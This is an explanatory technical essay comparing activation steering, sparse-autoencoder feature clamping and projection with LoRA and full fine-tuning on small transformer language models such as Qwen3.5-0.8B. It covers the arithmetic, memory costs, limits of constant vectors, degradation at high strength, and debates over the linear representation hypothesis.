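# Amplifying, suppressing and steering internal features of small language models, compared with full fine-tuning

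## Small models, their internal features, and what full fine-tuning involves

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Its output depends on two sets of numbers. The weights, also called parameters, are fixed once training ends, while the network computes the activations afresh for each text. Changing either set can change the model's behaviour. Full fine-tuning continues the training and may change every weight. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs, usually to strengthen (amplify) or weaken (suppress) a property they encode.

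Researchers often try both steering and fine-tuning on small language models, which here means models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Whether steering can replace fine-tuning depends on what the activations contain and on the resources fine-tuning requires.

### One token's path through a small transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Qwen3.5-0.8B, for example, is a model from February 2026 with 0.8 billion parameters. Its developer, Qwen, lists 24 layers and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that software splits text into before the model processes it.

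For each token the model looks up a row of 1,024 numbers in a table called the embedding. (The table alone holds about 254 million numbers, close to a third of the model.) That row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that belongs to each token and to which every layer adds its output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the rule for layer i as

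rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r₀ is the embedding, aᵢ is the output of the layer's attention block and mᵢ the output of its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between tokens. When the model processes "it", an attention block can copy information from the vector of the noun that "it" refers to. Qwen3.5-0.8B uses standard attention, which compares a token with all the earlier ones, in 6 of its 24 layers. The other 18 use a linear form that needs less computation and keeps a running summary of the text so far. Both forms add their results to the same stream.

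The MLP block processes each token separately. It expands the token's 1,024 numbers to 3,584 hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to 1,024. Each neuron therefore contributes its activation multiplied by one fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Qwen3.5-0.8B has 86,016 neurons across its 24 layers, as many as there are in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a model ten times the size.

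After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Qwen3.5-0.8B reuses its embedding table for these vectors. The comparison gives 248,320 scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

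*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two properties of the residual stream that matter for everything that follows. First, whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector that a researcher adds by hand at layer 10 is available to layers 11 to 24 in the same way as anything the model computed itself. Second, the stream has no privileged basis, which means that rotating it, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any single one of the stream's 1,024 numbers to mean anything by itself. If the stream carries meaning in simple units, those units should be directions in the 1,024-dimensional space.

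### Features, and why they are usually directions

A feature is a property of the text, or of the model's behaviour, that corresponds to an identifiable part of the activations. Examples might be "this text is in French" and "the subject of this sentence is plural". The rotation argument does not apply to the neurons inside an MLP block, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so researchers could reasonably hope to find one feature per neuron there.

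Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Suppressing that neuron to remove Korean would presumably also affect how the model handles citations.

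The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This is possible because a space of 1,024 dimensions, though limited to 1,024 directions at exact right angles, has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are present in any one text, their overlaps cause little interference.

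Bricken and colleagues also showed that a neuron can end up polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on both, although it is harder to interpret.

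Either way, the natural move is to stop looking at neurons one by one and to look for directions. Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this token, and b is a constant offset. The number of directions n exceeds the number of entries in x, so the equation has many solutions. Sparsity, the requirement that nearly all the strengths be zero on any given token, singles out one of them.

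A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that finds such a decomposition. Its encoder computes the strengths:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The vector eᵢ and the number cᵢ are learned, the dot stands for the inner product, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder is the sum in the previous equation, which gives a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

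‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

averaged over a great many activations. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The other penalises using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance. For their main analysis Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, using 8 billion activations. The same procedure works on the residual stream, which is where many steering experiments apply it.

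An SAE is trained without labels for the features it should find. It produces a numbered list of directions, and a person or, often now, another language model has to work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it most strongly. The decomposition is also inexact. Arora and colleagues list among its drawbacks the leftover error x − x̂, which has no interpretation, and the tendency of learned features to split into several or absorb one another. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to measure whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them.

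Work from late 2026 has reopened the case for treating individual neurons as features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects superposition as the explanation and estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features in transcoders, which are similar to SAEs, are near-copies of single neurons. It is less clear how well these findings apply to small models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) reports that a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 needs 37.9% of its neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, compared with 21.5% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

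### Full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from examples of the wanted behaviour, typically prompts with good answers. The usual loss is the average surprise of the model at the tokens of those answers:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of answer tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct one. Software runs a batch of examples through the model, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient, which gives for each weight the change in loss that a small change in that weight would cause. An optimizer then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a reward takes the place of the given ones, but the weights change by the same machinery.

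The main burden of full fine-tuning is the memory it needs. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. *SlideDP* (2026) lists the memory needed per parameter in a common set-up: 2 bytes for the weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weights and 8 for Adam's averages. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for running the model. Qwen3.5-0.8B therefore needs about 1.6 GB to run and 12.8 GB to train, not counting the activations that the backward pass requires.

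Measured figures run higher. *FZOO* (2025) lists the memory that models of several sizes occupied with texts of about 400 tokens, processed one at a time:

| Parameters | To run | 16 bytes × parameters | Full fine-tuning with Adam, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4 GB | 21 GB | 27 GB |
| 2.7 billion | 7 GB | 43 GB | 55 GB |
| 6.7 billion (for comparison) | 14 GB | 107 GB | 156 GB, on two processors |

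Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning needs even more memory, because the software that generates the answers also uses some. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the total at around 50 GB for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

### LoRA, the cheaper relative

Many studies that speak of "fine-tuning" in fact use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction made of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

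W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is an n_out × n_in matrix, then B is n_out × r and A is r × n_in, so there are r(n_in + n_out) numbers to train. The rank r is small, often about 8. One of the MLP matrices in Qwen3.5-0.8B has 1,024 × 3,584 entries, or about 3.7 million. A rank-8 correction to it trains only 36,864 numbers, about 1% as many.

Memory use falls by much less than the count of trained numbers, because the frozen weights still take up memory. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports 10,000 times fewer trained numbers for GPT-3 but only 3 times less memory.

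Is LoRA then a fair stand-in for full fine-tuning? The evidence is mixed. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* offers a reason why it might be: fine-tuning data are tiny beside the data of the original training, so it seems wasteful to spend a terabit of weights on recording what a megabit or gigabit of examples has to teach. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing that work, summarises the outcome as performance equal to full fine-tuning, when LoRA is well configured, for about 67% of the compute. (The argument would favour steering too, if it holds, since a steering vector is a smaller change still.)

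However, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning have a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA configurations, and suggested that this could cause the performance gaps between the two methods. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. An intervention that matches LoRA therefore does not necessarily match full fine-tuning.

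### Why researchers use small models

Memory is the main reason to make this comparison on small models. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB before activations, which is about the limit for one 80 GB processor without special memory-saving techniques. A research group working below that size can run full fine-tuning as a control on the same machine as the steering experiment. Groups with larger models tend to use LoRA instead and don't compare steering with full fine-tuning.

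Ready-made tools are also available for small models. Training an SAE on billions of activations is a large project, but Google has published Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski could draw on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

Small models have many weaknesses. Qwen recommends its 0.8-billion-parameter model for prototyping, task-specific fine-tuning and research, and warns that it is more likely than the larger versions to get stuck in endless loops in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In that mode it scores 11.9% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions with four options each, where random guessing would give 25%. The 2-billion version scores 51.6%. Endless looping is a promising target for an intervention on one feature because it is a specific failure. A lack of knowledge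 is much less promising, because amplification can only strengthen what is already in the model.

### What a comparison has to measure

Feature interventions and full fine-tuning can be compared on six criteria: how well they achieve the intended effect, how well the model keeps its other abilities, how many examples they need, how many parameters they train, how much compute the resulting model needs to run, and how easily the change can be undone.

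A comparison should report both the intended effect and the abilities the model retains. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that LoRA preserves more of the original model's performance outside the target domain than full fine-tuning does. A method that changes the model less will often look both weaker and safer, so if a table reports only one of these measures, the choice of measure can determine which method looks better. It is more useful to compare how much damage each method does at the same level of intended effect. Researchers should also tune both methods with equal care, because comparing a steering vector at the best of twenty strengths with fine-tuning at one default learning rate favors steering.

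Examples and trained numbers are easier to count, but the count can leave out earlier training. A steering vector for Qwen3.5-0.8B has 1,024 entries, while full fine-tuning adjusts about 800 million numbers. But if the vector came from an SAE, someone first trained millions of numbers on a very large set of activations. It is fair to ignore that training when the SAE is public and serves many purposes, but not when someone trains it for a single repair.

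Changing a model's weights adds slightly less computation at run time than working with its internal features. A fully fine-tuned model runs exactly as fast as the original, and so does one with LoRA's correction added into its weights. Adding a fixed vector at one layer takes a negligible 1,024 additions per token. Running an SAE alongside the model to read feature strengths takes more computation. An SAE with eight times as many features as the stream has entries would hold about 17 million numbers, 2% of the model's size.

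Steering is the easiest to reverse because one can stop it at any time, for a single user or in the middle of an answer. LoRA is nearly as easy to reverse because its correction can stay in a separate file. Sebastian Raschka notes that several such files can share one copy of the base model. Undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights, which takes up 1.6 GB for a model of 0.8 billion parameters. Reversibility therefore matters little for a model this small unless the behaviour has to switch on and off while the model is in use.

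## The operations and what they can do in principle

Interventions on features are simple arithmetic on activation vectors. Let x be the residual stream at one token and one layer, and let u be the unit vector in the feature's direction. The inner product u·x measures how far x extends along u. Steering along u changes this number and leaves the part of x perpendicular to u unchanged.

In a three-dimensional example, let x = (3, 1, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The strength of the feature on this token is then u·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

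### Adding, scaling, clamping and removing

The simplest operation adds a fixed amount of the direction:

x′ = x + αu

The number α is the steering strength. With α = 2 the example becomes (4.2, 2.6, 2), and the feature rises from 2.6 to 4.6. A negative α lowers the feature.

Scaling multiplies whatever strength the model computed:

x′ = x + (s − 1)(u·x)u

Doubling (s = 2) gives (4.56, 3.08, 2), with a strength of 5.2. Setting s to zero gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), which has no component along u at all. This is removal by projection, and papers usually write it with a matrix:

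x′ = x − (u·x)u = (I − uuᵀ)x

Here I is the identity matrix, and the matrix uuᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along u. A negative s reverses the feature, so s = −1 turns 2.6 into −2.6.

Clamping sets the strength to a chosen value c, whatever it was before:

x′ = x + (c − u·x)u

Clamping to 5 adds 2.4u and gives (4.44, 2.92, 2).

Doubling and clamping give almost the same result on this token, but different results on a token that lacks the feature, such as y = (0.8, −0.6, 2), where u·y = 0.

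| Operation | Strength on x (2.6 before) | Strength on y (0 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2u | 4.6 | 2 |
| Double | 5.2 | 0 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Remove by projection | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 2.6u | 0 | −2.6 |

Doubling strengthens the feature only where it already occurs. Clamping the feature to 5 on every token erases the difference between tokens that have it and tokens that don't. The last two rows matter for suppression because subtracting a fixed vector can cancel the feature on one token and push it well below zero on another. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports this problem in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in an experiment that changed the tense and aspect of verbs. Subtracting the vector for the old tense lowered performance by an average of 4% in the Llama model and 12.5% in the Qwen model. Removing only the projection mostly avoided the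 loss.

Clamping a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a few more steps. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual procedure. The software runs the SAE once and stores the error x − x̂. It then sets the strength of the chosen feature k to c, decodes again, and adds the error back. All the other features contribute the same amount before and after, so they cancel, and what is left is

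x′ = x + (c − fₖ(x))dₖ

where dₖ is the decoder direction of feature k. The edit is again a multiple of one direction. If the software did not add the error back, every token would also lose whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and nobody could separate that damage from the effect of the feature.

However, fₖ(x) is not the projection dₖ·x, because the encoder uses its own direction and, in the Gemma Scope SAEs, sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Suppose the decoder direction is u and the encoder computes 2.6 for the example, but the threshold is 3. The feature's strength is then 0, so clamping it to 5 adds 5u and raises the projection from 2.6 to 7.6. Clamping the feature to zero would leave this token unchanged, while removal by projection would take out the whole 2.6.

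Steering strengths do not carry over from one model to another. In the experiment on tense, useful values of α ran from 5 to 25 for the Llama model and from 100 to 250 for the Qwen model, because Qwen's activations are larger. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore measures strength relative to the length of the current activation:

x′ = x + α‖x‖u

The example has length √14, about 3.74, so a relative strength of 0.5 adds 1.87u. If a study uses the same few absolute strengths at every layer, the push may be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

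### When steering is a weight change

A linear layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, the bias. Adding a steering vector to its output gives

Wh + b + αu = Wh + (b + αu)

so steering with a constant vector is exactly a change to the bias. One can save the new bias in the model's file and run the model with no extra code. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to put steering, LoRA and direct weight changes into one formula, in which each method adds something to the layer's output. The table applies their scheme to one MLP output matrix of Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a row added for the rank-1 edit.

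| Method | What it adds to the output | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | αu | 1,024 |
| Rank-1 edit | (v·h)u | 4,608 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | BAh | 36,864 |
| Fine-tuning the whole matrix | ΔWh | 3,670,016 |

Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms in its linear layers, so there is no b to change. A weight edit can imitate a bias if some entry of h is nearly the same on every token. If that entry has mean μ, adding a vector δ to its column of W adds about μδ to the output at every token, which is a constant steering vector. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found such entries in the first three layers, including one with a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Syed trained an edit confined to the columns for four such entries, then replaced it with three fixed vectors added to the original model. With these vectors, the original model's most likely next token matched the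 edited model's 98.1% of the time, compared with 93.2% without them.

Removal by projection can move into the weights too. If a layer adds Wh to the stream, then taking out the component along u gives

Wh − u(uᵀWh) = (I − uuᵀ)Wh

so replacing W with (I − uuᵀ)W has the same effect on every input. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the edit column by column. Each column wⱼ is the vector that one neuron writes, and the edit turns it into wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u. At α = 1 the neuron no longer writes anything along u. At α = 6, the value in an edit that reduced the reasoning loops of Qwen3.5-0.8B (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*), it writes −5 times the original amount.

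Editing one layer's weights in this way leaves in place whatever earlier layers wrote along u. Suppose x = (3, 1, 2) is the sum of an earlier stream (2, 0, 1) and this layer's output (1, 1, 1). The earlier stream has a strength of 1.2 along u, and the layer adds 1.4. The weight edit changes the layer's output to (0.16, −0.12, 1), so the stream becomes (2.16, −0.12, 2), which still has a strength of 1.2. Applying projection to the stream itself would give (1.44, −1.08, 2), which has a strength of zero.

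Keeping u out of the stream entirely by editing weights requires editing the embedding table and the output matrix of every attention and MLP block. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, editing the embedding table also changes how the model scores the next token. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, so the edit must account for that step. If u is instead projected out at a single layer, later layers can write along it again. These differences can determine whether suppression works, so a paper that reports having "removed" a feature should specify where.

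The general rank-1 edit adds uvᵀ to W, where v is any vector with the same dimension as the layer's input h. The layer then adds (v·h)u to the stream, so the direction is always u but the amount depends on the token. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue for this reason that the edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B is a form of steering. An ordinary MLP neuron works the same way, which is why Shone and Dunlap call it a "context-gated steering vector". *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that LoRA of rank r is a sum of r such terms, with each row of A acting as v and the matching column of B as u.

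Steering can also be described as a change to the later layers that receive the steered stream. A matrix M that multiplies x + αu produces Mx + αMu, which is equivalent to adding a bias of αMu. If steering instead removes the stream's component along u, the output is M(I − uuᵀ)x, which is equivalent to a rank-1 edit of M. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a general theorem of this kind, in which changing SAE features is equivalent to a LoRA-style update of later weights plus a bias. The proof assumes that the network is locally linear and has no residual connections. The second assumption is a large one because the steered vector in a real transformer reaches every later layer, so an equivalent weight change would have to alter all of them together.

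Without assuming that the layers are linear, one can still compare small changes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, do this for the MLP block found in most current models:

MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

The matrices W_g and W_u expand the input, φ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and W_d projects back down. Shifting the input by Δh changes the two expansions by W_gΔh and W_uΔh. Fine-tuning changes them by ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h, which enter the formula in the same places. But fine-tuning also adds a term ΔW_d m, which has no counterpart when the shift comes before the block. Steering after the block can supply this term, which is one reason Adila and colleagues recommend it.

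Despite the similar form, a single shift before the block can reproduce few of the changes that fine-tuning could make, even on one token, because in Qwen3.5-0.8B the shift Δh has 1,024 entries while the two expansions have 7,168 between them. After the block, adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations reproduces any fine-tuned model perfectly. Adila and colleagues call this difference the oracle and use it only as a theoretical target, because computing it means running the fine-tuned model. It also varies from token to token. How well steering can replace fine-tuning therefore depends on how closely a simple rule can approximate the oracle.

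### What full fine-tuning can do that one direction cannot

Adding a constant vector shifts every token's activations equally at the layer where it is added. Its effects in later layers can still differ between tokens, because those layers apply nonlinear functions to the vector combined with each token's own activations. Constant vectors can therefore do more than shift all tokens equally, but there are changes they can't make.

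One limit appears in attention. In standard attention, the current token i assigns to each earlier token j the score (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ), where Q and K are the query and key matrices. The softmax function turns these scores into the shares in which the block mixes information from the earlier tokens. If we add a constant vector a to every token, and leave aside normalisation and the encoding of positions, the score becomes

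(Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) + (Qa)·(Kxⱼ) + terms that are the same for every j

The terms that are the same for every j cancel in the softmax, so the only remaining change is (Qa)·(Kxⱼ). This term raises the attention scores of certain kinds of earlier token by an amount that doesn't depend on the current token. A constant vector could therefore make every token attend more to names. It could not directly make verbs attend more to their subjects while adjectives attend more to the nouns they describe, because that rule depends on both tokens. Fine-tuning can add such a rule by changing Q and K.

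*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves a related result for linear attention. A rank-1 change to the value or output matrices, which determine what attention writes, always shifts the stream along one fixed direction, whereas the direction depends on the context if the change is to the query or key matrices, which determine which positions attention reads from. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this property by replacing the added vector with small trained changes to all four attention matrices.

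Fine-tuning can also make a layer compute a new function of its input. For example, if the stream is a single number x and the layer has a single neuron, the output might be x + ReLU(x), which doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged. Fine-tuning can turn this into the absolute value by changing the neuron's input weight from 1 to −1 and its output weight from 1 to 2, which gives x + 2ReLU(−x). For x = 3 the output is 3, and for x = −3 it is −3 + 6 = 3.

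Steering cannot do this. Adding a constant after the layer moves the whole graph up or down, and adding one before the layer also moves the point where the graph bends. Scaling multiplies both slopes by the same factor. To obtain the absolute value one has to reverse the slope for negative numbers and leave it rising for positive ones. Adila and colleagues use a similar example to show that steering ties x and ReLU(x) together, because it acts on their sum. (They also show that fine-tuning has limits of its own, since it cannot rescale the x that travels along the residual stream. But their proof holds the neurons' responses fixed and lets fine-tuning change only the output matrix, so it does not apply to full fine-tuning, which can change what the neurons respond to.)

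Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how often these limits matter in practice in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. Using models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained one constant vector per layer to imitate a model that had gone through reinforcement learning. On most tasks the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain. They did much worse when the imitated model differed more from the original. In that case full fine-tuning did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors. A vector also did worse near the output, where few layers remain to turn a constant shift into effects that depend on the text.

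Cai and colleagues then let the strength of the vector vary from token to token. This improved the results at all four late layers they tried, but a control with the same number of trained parameters and a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement. So the constant vector fell short near the output because it did not depend on the input. For many behaviours, then, a constant vector is enough in principle, and reinforcement learning seems to make changes that suit it unusually well.

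### Why too much strength breaks the text

The formulas for addition and clamping set no upper limit on strength, but models do not tolerate much. Part of the reason is normalisation. Before a block processes the residual stream, most current models divide it by the root mean square of its entries:

norm(x) = x / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)/n)

A learned factor then rescales each entry, but this step doesn't matter for the example. The block receives only the relative sizes of the stream's components, so amplifying one direction shrinks all the others in its input.

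| Amount of u added | Stream | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 2) | (1.39, 0.46, 0.93) |
| 2 | (4.2, 2.6, 2) | (1.37, 0.85, 0.65) |
| 20 | (15, 17, 2) | (1.14, 1.29, 0.15) |
| Without limit | – | (1.04, 1.39, 0) |

Adding u does not change the third entry, but at a strength of 20 the next block receives only a sixth of that entry's original value. In a real model, the directions that shrink hold the topic, the sentence's grammar and everything else the model needs to continue the text.

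In the limit of large α, the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt. Each block normalises its input, so what it adds to the stream stays bounded while αu grows, and after the last normalisation only the direction u is left at every token. If the software always picks the most likely next token, it will repeat that token forever. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses the same limit by separating the part of the vector that the residual connections carry straight to the output from its other effects.

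Text usually degrades long before this. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how strong steering moves activations away from their usual lengths and directions, which causes repetition and loss of fluency. To counter this, it rescales the steered activation to its original length and keeps its projection on the steering vector within a set range. Rescaling only partly helps. Normalisation ignores length, so the next block receives the same input with or without rescaling, and the third entry in the table would still be 0.15. Rescaling does restore the balance between the stream and the vectors that later layers add, which would otherwise be too small to have much effect. Limiting the projection addresses the cause of the degradation more directly.

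Xu and colleagues measured the trade-off between preference and utility in models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. For each prompt they took a pair of answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They measured preference as the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They measured utility as the log-odds of the sum of those probabilities, which falls when the model gives more probability to other text. As steering strength increased, preference rose almost linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions.

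When Xu and colleagues multiplied each change by an adjustable strength, the curves had much the same shape for steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes. Some of steering's apparent weakness may therefore come from using a high strength, which would cause similar problems with any method, so a fair comparison should measure each method across the full range of strengths. The utility measure is narrow, however, because it would also fall if the model switched to a third, sensible review.

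Xu and colleagues explain the decline by supposing that normal activations lie close to a low-dimensional region and that later layers handle activations worse the further they are from it. This is plausible, but the good fit of their curves to the data is only modest evidence for it, because they assume that the region exists and choose a flexible formula for the decline. Normalisation would produce a similar decline without such a region.

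Suppression by projection is safer in this respect, because it never adds more than the model had already computed. It can still do harm if other computations depend on the direction it removes.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that there are directions, like u, that correspond to features. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) makes this more exact with two claims taken from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. According to "composition as addition", a model represents several features together by adding their vectors, so the vector for informal feedback would be the vector for feedback plus the vector for informality. According to "intensity as scaling", a longer vector in the same direction means that the feature is stronger or that the model is more confident of it.

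Steering relies on two assumptions. The first is that scaling a feature changes its intensity, so doubling it should produce more of the same thing. The second is that adding features combines them, so adding two steering vectors should produce both effects. As Hewitt accepts, there is evidence for these assumptions, since steering by addition often works and simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations.

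Hewitt presents a counterexample to each claim. In one experiment, he found a single direction v and four strengths, each of which steered the model toward a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not toward the other three. If scaling a vector always changed the intensity of a behaviour, a longer v should have produced more of the same behaviour. In the other experiment, he found two vectors that each steered well toward their own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

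It may seem strange that one direction could do four jobs, but it takes very little machinery. Three ReLU neurons can compute

ReLU(α − 1) − 2ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

which is zero for any α below 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is zero again from α = 3 onward. A set of neurons like this responds to one range of strengths and ignores the rest, and another set could respond to another range. A model has thousands of neurons in each layer, and a search over all possible directions can look for one along which different groups switch on in turn. (Hewitt does not claim that this is the mechanism. The example shows only that nothing in the architecture rules such behaviour out.)

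### Are the counterexamples natural?

Hewitt found his vectors by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions too much. One might object that optimisation will find any vector that produces the wanted output, including vectors that the model never produces by itself. The hypothesis is about how a model represents things when it processes ordinary text, so on this view the behaviour of such vectors has little bearing on it.

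Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to call the alternatives more natural. A difference in means is an average over points in a high-dimensional space, which is also an odd object, and it isn't clear that an SAE's directions are the model's own units. He adds that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and interfere less with other behaviour. He says anyone who thinks the distinction is crucial should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

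The reply holds for difference in means and SAEs, but the point about performance doesn't support it, because a vector can steer well without being anything the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour, so a vector's success does not show how the model represents the concept. The simplest case is a vector with an extra component that has no effect on any later layer.

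Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, forcing each set to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first set reached 67.5% on a test of scientific knowledge and the eighth still reached 62.0%, which suggests that there is no single direction for answering science questions.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tested whether steering vectors match SAE features for the same concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a 2-billion-parameter model. If they do, decomposing a steering vector with the SAE should rank the feature for its concept near the top. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers, the right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This could mean that the steering vectors do not represent their concepts, or that the SAE features or their labels are wrong. Either way, it is harder to defend the hypothesis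 by appealing to natural vectors, because steering vectors and SAE features are the two leading candidates and they rarely match.

One could test this objection by recording how strongly ordinary text activates Hewitt's direction v. If ordinary activations never come near three of his four strengths, the hypothesis that intensity is scaling could still hold within the range the model actually uses. If they do, the hypothesis is doubtful even within that range.

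Hewitt distinguishes the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from the weak form, that some are, and he grants that his experiments do not rule out the weak form. The results of Xu and colleagues also fit the weak form, since the preference rose almost linearly with the strength of the vector over a limited range of small strengths.

That is enough to justify trying a steering vector, but each strength and each combination of vectors needs its own test. A vector that makes answers somewhat more polite at a strength of 2 may not make them much more polite at 8, and it may stop working after someone adds a second vector for brevity.

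## How the feature to be changed is found and chosen

Adding, clamping and projection all need a direction u. Researchers can find one without training the intervention itself, by comparing texts, searching the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), looking through the model's own neurons, or starting from a few words. Full fine-tuning has no such step, because the gradient shows how every weight should change. Steering can therefore fail because somebody picked the wrong direction, which is not a risk in full fine-tuning.

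### Contrasting texts

The simplest recipe is difference in means. A researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs the model on both, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, write it for N pairs of texts as

v = (1/N) Σ (h(x⁺) − h(x⁻))

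where x⁺ is the text with the property, x⁻ is its partner without it, and h gives the activation. The method grew out of activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which needs only one pair of contrasting prompts. Averaging over many pairs removes more of what is peculiar to any one of them.

Suppose two polite texts give the activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), and two rude ones give (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). The averages are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (3, 1, 0). The third entry varies from text to text, but its average is the same in both sets, so it cancels. If that entry encoded whether a text was about food, and the polite texts were all restaurant reviews while the rude ones were about other subjects, it would not cancel, and the vector would push the model toward food as well as politeness.

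Researchers therefore try to write pairs that differ in only one respect. Real text is often worse than invented text for this purpose. Wang, Hsu and colleagues found that, for the edit that reduced loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a direction from short synthetic examples worked substantially better than one from the model's real outputs.

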